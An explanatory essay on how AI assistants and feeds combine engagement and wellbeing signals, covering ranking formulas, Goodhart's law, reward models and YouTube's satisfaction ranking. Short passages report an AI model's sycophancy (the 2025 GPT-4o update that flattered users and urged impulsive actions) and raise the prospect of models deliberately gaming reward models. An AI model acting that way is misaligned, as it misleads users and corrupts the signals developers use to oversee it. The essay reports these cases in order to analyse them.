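# Combining several wellbeing signals in AI systems without reducing them to engagement

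## What engagement, wellbeing signals and feedback loops are

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, or recommendation feeds such as the For You timeline on X, measure how people respond to them. They use the results to adjust the system, then measure again to judge whether the change was an improvement. A signal is any measurement used in this way. It may be a click, a rating, a survey answer or a score that one program gives to another program's output.

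Most signals in daily use record engagement, meaning user behaviour that a company can log, such as clicks, messages, minutes spent and return visits. A review by researchers from universities, platforms and civil society, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), defines engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By this definition, engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that value.

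Early recommenders relied on users' stated opinions rather than their behaviour. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for sorting posts on the discussion network Usenet, had readers rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later relied on star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, attributes the shift to behaviour to the difficulty of getting people to rate everything they read or watched. Clicks and purchases could be recorded without asking users to do anything extra. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.

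Logs don't record wellbeing directly, and wellbeing has many aspects. A company that wants to use wellbeing to guide its decisions therefore needs several signals, and has to decide what to do when they conflict.

### Three places where companies combine signals

Companies combine signals when they train a system, choose between versions, and monitor it after release. In a feed, the ranking formula is the counterpart of training. The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the version released in 2025. When someone opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. Models predict how the person will react to each post. Filters, which run both before and after the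 predictions, remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. The last stage mixes the top posts with advertisements.

The ranking stage has to turn many predictions into one score. Write p₁ for the predicted probability that this user will like the post, p₂ for the probability of a reply, and so on, and give each action a fixed weight w. The score is then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. In August 2026 X published the weights it uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. The last figure is less drastic than it looks. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than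 that of a like.

An invented post might have a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.005% of a report. Multiplied by their weights, these come to 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and about −0.012, for a score of roughly 0.108. One percentage point of reply probability counts for as much as ten points of like probability. That ratio is an exchange rate, the amount of one thing that a rule trades for one more unit of another. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that an additive formula makes every predicted action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. They also distinguish forecasting how people will react from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X has changed its own judgement. It used to give a reply a weight of 13.5, which made one point of reply probability worth 27 points of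 like probability.

Assistants go through a comparable process during training, before any user sees the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then has it answer prompts. Reward signals rate the answers, and each update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. In many systems the rating comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good a response is. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weighting of these signals shapes how the finished assistant behaves. Unlike in X's formula, nobody can read the weightings off the finished model, because its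 parameters reflect their combined effect and don't record them separately.

The second place is the choice between versions. Companies usually run an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, along with automated evaluations and the impressions of expert testers. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several scores into one score, ranking or decision. At this stage, the procedure is often a discussion in a meeting. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news feed whose designers want more political diversity. If the new version raises diversity but lowers engagement, teams negotiate over whether the gain justifies the drop. After launching it, they may set a numeric guardrail, which limits how far later changes may reduce diversity.

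The third place is monitoring after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The episode involved all three places. In training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The A/B test results looked good, though some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began to restore the old version on Monday. Monitoring can also mean counting how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour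 in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

These places form a feedback loop in which signals change the system, the system changes what users do and feel, and that changes the next round of signals. Suppose an assistant becomes more agreeable because people give agreeable answers a thumbs-up. Users who enjoy agreement may come back more often and rate more answers, while users who wanted objections may gradually stop using it. The next batch of ratings then favours agreement even more, although no individual has changed their mind. How strong such loops are in practice is an empirical question. Stray and colleagues cite simulations in which optimising for engagement narrows what each user sees, but also a study in which personalised news selections were no less diverse than those made by human editors.

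### Five kinds of signal

Logged behaviour is the easiest signal to collect and supplies many orders of magnitude more data than any survey can, but it is hard to interpret. Dwell time, the time someone spends on an item, is a common stand-in for satisfaction, yet it also varies with the item's place in the list and with the reader. For example, older people who read more slowly will look more satisfied than they are. Collecting this much behavioural data also reduces users' privacy.

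One-tap ratings, such as ChatGPT's thumbs or the "Not interested" button on X, differ from clicks because users give them as deliberate feedback to the company. They take little effort, but most people don't use them. At the workshop behind *Beyond Engagement*, participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control. Partnership on AI notes that buttons like "see less often" give users little idea of what will happen when they press them. Ratings also record a user's immediate reaction, and OpenAI found that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

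Platforms can use short surveys to ask users almost anything. Facebook has asked people whether a post was "worth your time", and YouTube asks how satisfied they are with its recommendations. But people tire of frequent surveys, and those who still answer differ from those who don't. Since platforms get few answers, they train a model to predict how each user would have replied, then add that prediction to the ranking formula alongside predicted clicks and likes. The prediction is itself a proxy, so the company has to keep checking it against real answers.

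Psychologists have developed longer questionnaires and tested them for reliability (repeated measurements agree) and validity (the answers track what they are meant to track). One life satisfaction scale, for example, asks people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". To measure the effect of a product change, the engineering standard IEEE 7010 recommends measuring wellbeing before and after, then comparing the difference with that in a control group of non-users, which is rigorous but slow. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, judge surveys of this type too costly for settings that change as fast as the adoption of AI at work. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* also notes that the effect of any one small change is hard to isolate, because wellbeing depends on the rest of a person's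 life.

The newest kind of signal is a score from a language model that acts as judge. It takes over work that platforms have long given to paid human raters, whose labels are expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and who may be harmed by some of the material they view. The Gradient suggests that language models can, with caveats, infer emotions from messages, detect conflict and interview users about how a product affects them. X already has a language model, Grok, annotate posts, and uses the annotations in moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer could see in the code that Grok's output enters the pipeline, but outsiders could not check how it was produced because X had not released the prompts, the model's weights or the logic behind it. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the fuller release of August 2026 still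 left out the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking. A company that uses such a judge has to find out how closely its scores match what people would say about themselves.

The five kinds differ in what they measure as well as in what they cost to collect. A thumbs-up rates one answer, while a life-satisfaction scale covers a person's whole life, in which the assistant may play a minor part, and the result can take months to change. A company that puts both into one formula is combining measures with very different timescales.

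### The dimensions of flourishing

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of suffering, while desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, regardless of how one feels. Researchers who measure wellbeing mostly avoid this dispute by listing aspects of life that nearly everyone cares about, called dimensions, and measuring each one separately. Flourishing is the usual word for wellbeing in this broad sense, a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good.

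The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele lists six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of meaning or purpose, good character, social relationships, and financial security. He treats the first five as valuable in themselves and financial security as a means of sustaining them, with diminishing returns once a person has enough. Ruan and colleagues cite surveys across many countries in which people in nearly every culture value these domains, and they treat the list as a starting point that others may extend.

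Two other frameworks come up often. The psychologist Carol Ryff divides psychological wellbeing into six components: autonomy, self-acceptance, good relations with other people, personal growth, purpose in life, and environmental mastery, which is roughly the ability to manage one's surroundings. Martin Seligman's PERMA stands for positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Relationships and meaning or purpose appear on all three lists, and Seligman's positive emotions are similar to VanderWeele's happiness. Only VanderWeele has separate categories for health and money, and only Ryff has one for autonomy. "Engagement" in PERMA means absorption in what one is doing, not logged usage time.

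A person can do well on some dimensions and badly on others, and so can the users of a product.

### An invented example

Suppose a company builds three versions of an assistant and tests each on a separate group of users. It then scores each group from 0 to 100 on mood, relationships and independent judgement, where higher is better. Mood and relationships correspond to VanderWeele's domains of happiness and relationships, and independent judgement is closest to Ryff's autonomy. The scores are invented, but assume for now that they are accurate and that the versions caused the differences between groups.

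| Version | Mood | Relationships | Independent judgement | Daily use (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 75 | 45 | 50 | 30 |

A company that chooses by engagement releases A, which people use twice as long as B. A scores 35 points higher than B on mood and 5 higher on independent judgement, but 25 lower on relationships, so the wellbeing scores do not show that the choice is a mistake. None of the three versions is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on one. Economists call each such version Pareto-optimal, and none can be ruled out without weighing gains on one dimension against losses on another. Whether A's gains make up for its loss is a question of offsetting, which economists call compensation.

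There are four main positions on how a company could better choose which version to release. The first is to replace minutes with a single measure closer to wellbeing, such as life satisfaction, and release the version that does best on it. The second is to use a weighted score, which means multiplying each dimension's score by a weight for its importance, adding up the results and choosing the version with the highest total. The third is to limit offsetting, so that strong scores make up for weak ones only to a certain extent, for instance by setting a floor, a minimum score on a dimension that gains elsewhere can't offset. The fourth is to keep the dimensions separate, report the whole profile (the list of scores without a total) and leave the decision to people who can see what each version gives up.

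Some proposals combine a weighted sum with protection for each dimension. For example, Ruan and colleagues define flourishing as a weighted sum over six dimensions of their own, and also call for safeguards against unacceptable losses on any one of them.

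## Why maximising engagement can lower wellbeing

Engagement often goes along with value, since people usually watch more of a series they enjoy and go back to an assistant that has helped them. But when a company selects for engagement, it can break this link. Economists and computer scientists have described several ways this can happen. Their arguments are theoretical and depend on assumptions that fit some products better than others. Trials on real users provide separate evidence.

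### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a looser form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

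Noise is the mildest problem with using engagement to measure value. Suppose a company tests many versions of a feed, and the minutes people spend on each depend equally on its value to them and on chance. If both follow a bell curve, a version that scores two points above average on minutes will typically be only one point above average in value. The company overestimates its gain but still gains something, and a statistician who knows how noisy the minutes are can correct the estimate.

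If a measure is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, raising the measure may not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher, because informative answers tend to be long. Training an assistant to maximise that score would make its answers longer but no better. A correlation can also hold in the ordinary range and fail at the extremes. Half an hour a day on a language app may be a sign that the app is working, but nine hours probably isn't.

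Finally, someone may game the proxy on purpose, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes. A creator who knows that a feed rewards replies can plant mistakes in posts to attract corrections. AI systems might do this too. *Scaling Laws* suggests that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but that stronger ones might one day do so.

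Testing more versions of a system and picking the one with the highest engagement still improves wellbeing if the two differ only by ordinary noise. If engagement can be exploited, however, more testing can lower wellbeing. This can happen without anyone exploiting it deliberately, because a search through enough versions will find some with inflated engagement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and proves that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur (the tail of the discrepancy).

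Suppose a company scores 1,000 versions of a feed by daily use. Genuine improvements add at most ten minutes, but ten versions contain a trick, such as hiding the way out, that adds an hour and annoys people. The top-scoring version will contain a trick, even though a version picked at random from the better-scoring half almost certainly won't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative among top scorers but the goal still reaches its maximum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarises these results, optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

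Engagement is therefore a fair guide to wellbeing when a company is choosing among a few similar versions, or when no change can increase use by much without also helping the user. The company cannot tell from logs alone whether a change could increase use without helping, because logs record total use without separating the use that helps the user from the use that doesn't.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

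Conflict within the user may be one reason engagement and wellbeing diverge. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm. They assume a platform run only to benefit its users, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

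In the model, a user with two selves goes through a stream of items. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they would otherwise be doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability m, that reaction makes the user move on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content and m its moreishness.

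A session then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep the session going for another m/(1 − m) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Together:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The platform observes session length but not net value. Greater span and greater moreishness both lengthen the session, but span raises net value (provided v is greater than W) and moreishness lowers it. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

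| Content | Span (q) | Moreishness (m) | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

When sessions grow from two items to four, the platform cannot tell from their length whether net value has doubled or halved. If it keeps making content more moreish, sessions lengthen until net value reaches zero at m = 0.8. Past that point, the reflective self expects a net loss from visiting, and the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

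Some moreishness can be good for users. Suppose that whatever makes an item harder to put down also makes it more enjoyable, so that v rises from 3 towards 5 as m rises from 0 towards 1. Net value then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5, with sessions of three items, before falling to zero, with sessions of between nine and ten items, where engagement is highest. A platform that maximised engagement would therefore increase net value at first, but continue well past its peak.

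Engagement can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. One clear video solves the problem quickly, while a series of confusing ones takes longer and is worth less. In the formulas, one video worth 10 gives a one-item session with a net value of 9, while videos worth 2 each, with a span of 0.8, give a five-item session with a net value of 5. An assistant that takes five exchanges to settle something it could have settled in one would likewise score higher on engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value per item.

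Maximising engagement comes close to maximising net value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give an upper bound on the shortfall. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values per item lie between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best content holds people for four items. The best content then has a net value of about 8, and the most engaging content falls short of that by less than 1.

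A platform can look for signs of which kind of content it has by asking people after a session how worthwhile it was and checking whether their ratings rise or fall as sessions get longer. If ratings rise and then fall, the content is probably valuable but also moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming. The platform can also check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer visitors, or suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately.

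The argument relies most on treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. On this view, someone who enjoys an evening of football and then feels they ought to have been reading might have wasted the evening. The model also assumes that the reflective self knows what to expect from an average visit and stays away if it expects to be worse off. Maximising engagement can therefore wipe out the benefit of a platform but cannot, on average, leave users worse off than if they had never opened it. That could happen only if people misjudged their visits or formed habits that changed what they wanted later, and the model leaves habits out.

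The model also does not show whether platforms in practice drift towards crisps or salad. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they drift towards crisps. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour ends up favouring content that provokes them. Feedback loops then amplify the tendency. This position paper gives reasons to expect the drift but does not measure it.

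### What the proxy leaves out

People want many things, and engagement covers only some of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who wants more of several attributes of the world. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine increases the proxy step by step as far as it can. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the machine has used these up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

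The theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. The missing attributes fall even if the machine's objective doesn't penalise them, because they use resources that could raise the proxy elsewhere.

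Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources towards these two, it can reach 5 on all four attributes, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to about 14, but the total has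 fallen to about 14, lower than at the start. If revenue is left out because it mainly benefits the company, the sum of the other three attributes peaks earlier and is already falling by the time all four reach 5.

A further theorem covers larger losses. It applies when a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or is harder to produce than the one before. Under this condition, if an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, total utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

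Both theorems assume scarcity. Sleep, friends and a feed compete for the same hours, so the assumption fits products that earn money from each minute of use. It fits less well when revenue doesn't depend on time spent. For example, if lonely users tended to cancel their subscriptions, a company that maximised subscriptions would have a reason to protect its users' friendships.

The theorems also concern a machine that optimises a fixed proxy to its limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in a proxy raise total utility if the machine wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Designers can achieve a series of these improvements by revising the proxy often enough. Another solution is to make the machine leave attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, but this is hard when there are many of them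 and nobody has a full list.

Adding wellbeing to the proxy may not be enough if engagement stays in it. An app needs people's attention before it can help them, so attention is a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a system gets a large reward for reaching its final goal, but can also earn an average of one-twentieth of that amount by staying at an intermediate stage. Pursuing the goal commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate stage. The case shows that a small reward for a means can do great damage, but not how often this happens in real products.

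### Rewarding the measurable task

Economists faced a similar problem when studying how firms pay employees. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares choosing a reward for an AI system to the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) designs incentives for a worker (the agent) whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

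Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. It can also encourage people to game the measure. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her classes answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

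Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills exactly but cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking. Write B₁ for what the school gains from one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ for the same on thinking. Let k be the effort a teacher withdraws from thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then

bonus = B₁ − kB₂

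If teaching basic skills and teaching thinking are each worth 1 per unit, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking, the best bonus for basic skills is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the bonus should be higher than 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same effort, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if other tasks are easy to measure.

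For a feed, k is the extent to which extra engagement displaces the parts of wellbeing the company does not measure. If it displaces them, the company should reward engagement less than its direct benefit would suggest, and perhaps not at all. The company should reward engagement more if engagement and those parts of wellbeing support each other, as they might on a language app.

The comparison with employees is imperfect because a fixed wage relies on people willingly doing some unrewarded work, whereas a ranking formula cannot rank anything without a reward. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to optimise less hard, a remedy for flawed objectives that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* traces to several earlier works. An assistant that already behaves reasonably after learning from examples might keep more of that behaviour if its developer trained it only lightly on ratings.

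### Counting choices but not their value

Maximising engagement can leave users worse off even if they always choose what is best for them, because a click records that they chose something but not how much it was worth to them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items on each visit. The user takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment, or neither. Popular items have a similar, moderate value for everyone. Niche items have a high value for a few fans and a negative value for everyone else, averaging zero across users. If one user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to the fan and −1 to anyone else, before adding a random element that varies from item to item.

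Engagement in this model is the number of visits on which the user picks something, with later visits counting for less. When fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing those items. If popular items are worth 1, a user who sees two of them picks one on about 84% of visits. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to about 76% for non-fans. For a fan it rises to nearly 100%, a gain of only about 16 percentage points however much the fan enjoys the item.

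Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that begins by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. After every visit, the platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. When fans are very rare, about nine in ten of the other users see only one niche item before the switch, so the experiment loses little engagement. If the platform counts only the present visit, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If it values each visit at 99% of the one before, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. As the platform gives more weight to future visits, the policy approaches the best possible result for both engagement and utility, even though it never measures utility.

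The 53.4% is an average over all users, and the gain comes from the fans. Besbes and colleagues calculate it for the limit in which the share of fans approaches zero and their enjoyment grows correspondingly large. With one fan in 100, 99 people lose a little so that one can gain a lot. This is a clear improvement in total utility, but someone who cares about how benefits are spread might not see it as an improvement.

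Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a less extreme spread of values, where the platform did not know in advance what the items were worth. The platform showed both types for a fixed period, then showed only the type the user had picked more often. Compared with showing only popular items, this again lowered engagement slightly and raised utility considerably, provided that few people valued the niche items. When people differ little in how strongly they like things, counting their choices loses less information, so engagement is a better guide.

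The model leaves out the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. If users chose on impulse, the platform could mistake a niche item that is merely hard to put down for one they love. Trying out a niche item also does little to reduce the chance that a user picks something, because the platform shows two items at once. With only one slot, the niche item would replace the popular one, and that chance would fall from 73% to 27% for someone who is not a fan. An assistant that gives one answer at a time is closer to the one-slot case.

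## The case for one better number

In the models above, engagement fails as a target because it is the wrong quantity for the company to increase. One response is to keep a single target but choose one that tracks wellbeing more closely.

The main argument for a single score is that a company has to choose one version of its AI system to release, however many measurements it studies. If it chooses consistently over many decisions, it acts as though it were scoring the versions on one scale. It might as well write that scale down so that people can check it.

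### From consistent choices to a single scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that makes this argument precise. It concerns preferences between options with uncertain outcomes, so it suits the release decision, since no test shows exactly how a version will affect its users. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the theorem's four axioms, or consistency conditions, using apples, bananas and chocolate, but the axioms apply equally to versions of an assistant.

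Completeness means that for any two prospects, the company either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging the two equally good, which differs from having no view. Transitivity means that if the company prefers B to C and C to A, it also prefers B to A. Independence means that if it prefers B to C, it also prefers a coin toss between B and A to a toss of the same coin between C and A. Continuity means that if C ranks between B and A, some gamble between B and A is exactly as good as C.

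The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a single scale represents them, where a gamble's score is the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Continuity gives a way to build the scale. Suppose a company ranks B first and A last, and sets B at 100 and A at 0. If it is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, then C scores 70. The endpoints are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once the company sets them, its preferences determine every other score.

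Completeness is the axiom that critics of a single scale most often reject. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who represents all goals by one number must assume there are no such cases. The release decision does not show that completeness holds, because a company that must pick a version can do so without a preference. It might pick A this year and B next year from the same scores and consider neither choice a mistake.

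### Whether one reward is enough

AI researchers have had a similar argument about training. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, called a reward, at each step and learns by trial and error to maximise the total. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected total of one such number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

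In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to store them, and memory to find them again. They argued that one number can also cover several objectives, as a weighted combination of them. The number can also come from people, through clicks, thumbs-up ratings or surveys.

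This hypothesis gives little help in choosing a number for wellbeing. Silver and colleagues expect many rewards to produce intelligence, including one point for every round pebble a system collects. If rewarding pebble collection would produce intelligence as well as rewarding wellbeing would, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its designers chose the right number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the pebble collector to a thought experiment about a superintelligent system that enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

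Vamplew and colleagues also argue that one number (a scalar) cannot express every goal. For example, when safety and comfort both vary continuously, no single number can represent a rule that always puts safety first and uses comfort only to break ties. This rule violates continuity because no gain in comfort can justify even a tiny risk to safety.

Their practical objections apply even to goals that one number can express. A system that has learned only from a total has no basis for adapting when its designers change their priorities, while one that has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost at once. When something goes wrong, the only explanation for a decision based on the total is that it maximised the reward. With separate objectives, people can see which trade-off the system made and what would have happened under a different one.

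They also draw on biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and although parts of the human brain may value these on a common scale, their relative values shift with context. This is weaker evidence against a single scale than it may seem, because a scale can value water more for a thirsty animal if it takes thirst into account.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. The four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. Suppose the same experience t comes before either of two possible futures. The preference between the futures may then shrink, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that depends only on t, but it must not reverse. When all five axioms hold, the value of t followed by a future h is

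value(t, then h) = reward(t) + γ(t) × value(h)

Wellbeing can easily break the fifth axiom. After a day with friends, someone might benefit more from an hour with an assistant than from another hour with friends, but after a day with the assistant, the reverse might be true. The preference depends on what came before, so no reward calculated from the latest hour alone can capture it. Designers can fix this by basing the reward on more information, such as how the person spent the rest of the day. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that rewards based only on the latest step cannot express some tasks, and gave algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it.

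A floor can break the original axioms. Suppose a company maximises average mood but requires an average relationships score of at least 50 across its users. Version D scores 60 on mood and 50 on relationships, while version E scores 90 and 40, so the company has to choose D. Now suppose half the users will receive version F, which scores 50 and 70, and the company is choosing between D and E for the other half. With D, the averages are 55 for mood and 60 for relationships. With E, they are 70 and 55. Both now meet the floor, so the company switches to E.

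This switch violates independence, because F is the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. The theorem can't show whether the floor is a mistake or independence is too strict, so a person's answer will depend on whether they trust the axioms or the floor more.

### Long-term satisfaction on YouTube

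YouTube ranks videos by a number meant to be better than clicks or minutes. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software, as on X, gathers candidates and predicts how the user will react to each. YouTube used to combine these predictions with a hand-designed formula, which engineers tuned by automated search. The Learned Ranking Function replaces that formula with small neural networks, which learn from the past few days of user activity how to maximise long-term satisfaction.

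The system assumes that people read a list from the top and, at each video, click on it, skip it or give up on the list. It makes four estimates:

- the probability that the user clicks on a video when they reach it
- the probability that they give up at that point
- their future satisfaction if they click
- their future satisfaction if they leave without clicking on anything.

The third estimate minus the fourth is the video's lift, the satisfaction that a click adds. The system then ranks videos by

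click probability ÷ (click probability + giving-up probability) × lift

For example, suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 1.5, so it scores about 0.83 × 1.5 = 1.25. B goes first, although it is less likely to get a click and adds less when it does. Users who skip B can still click on A, but putting A first would make 10% of users give up before seeing B.

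Wu and colleagues tested the system on live traffic in experiments lasting weeks. A simplified version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% compared with the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Accounting for the chance that people give up added another 0.66%. In another test, they set the value of leaving without a click to zero. Satisfaction from recommendations on the page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. People who leave one page may come back through the home page or a search, and the altered system did not count the value of those visits. Maximising satisfaction over too small a part of the product could therefore lower satisfaction across YouTube.

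YouTube also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. The formal aim is to maximise satisfaction while keeping each of these above a minimum. The system adds the secondary objectives to the score using weights that it keeps recalculating as it trains. It looks for weights that change the main score as little as possible while keeping the final score sufficiently correlated with each secondary objective. It checks these correlations on videos it has randomly moved to the top, so the check depends less on its own earlier rankings. One change to the model's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15% before the researchers introduced this method, and by 1.46% afterwards.

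YouTube therefore sorts videos by one score, which combines satisfaction with other signals. The experiments are good evidence that a platform can raise a satisfaction measure by ranking for it directly, but weaker evidence about wellbeing. The researchers trained and judged the system on much the same measure, satisfaction with videos, and people may enjoy videos that they lose sleep to watch.

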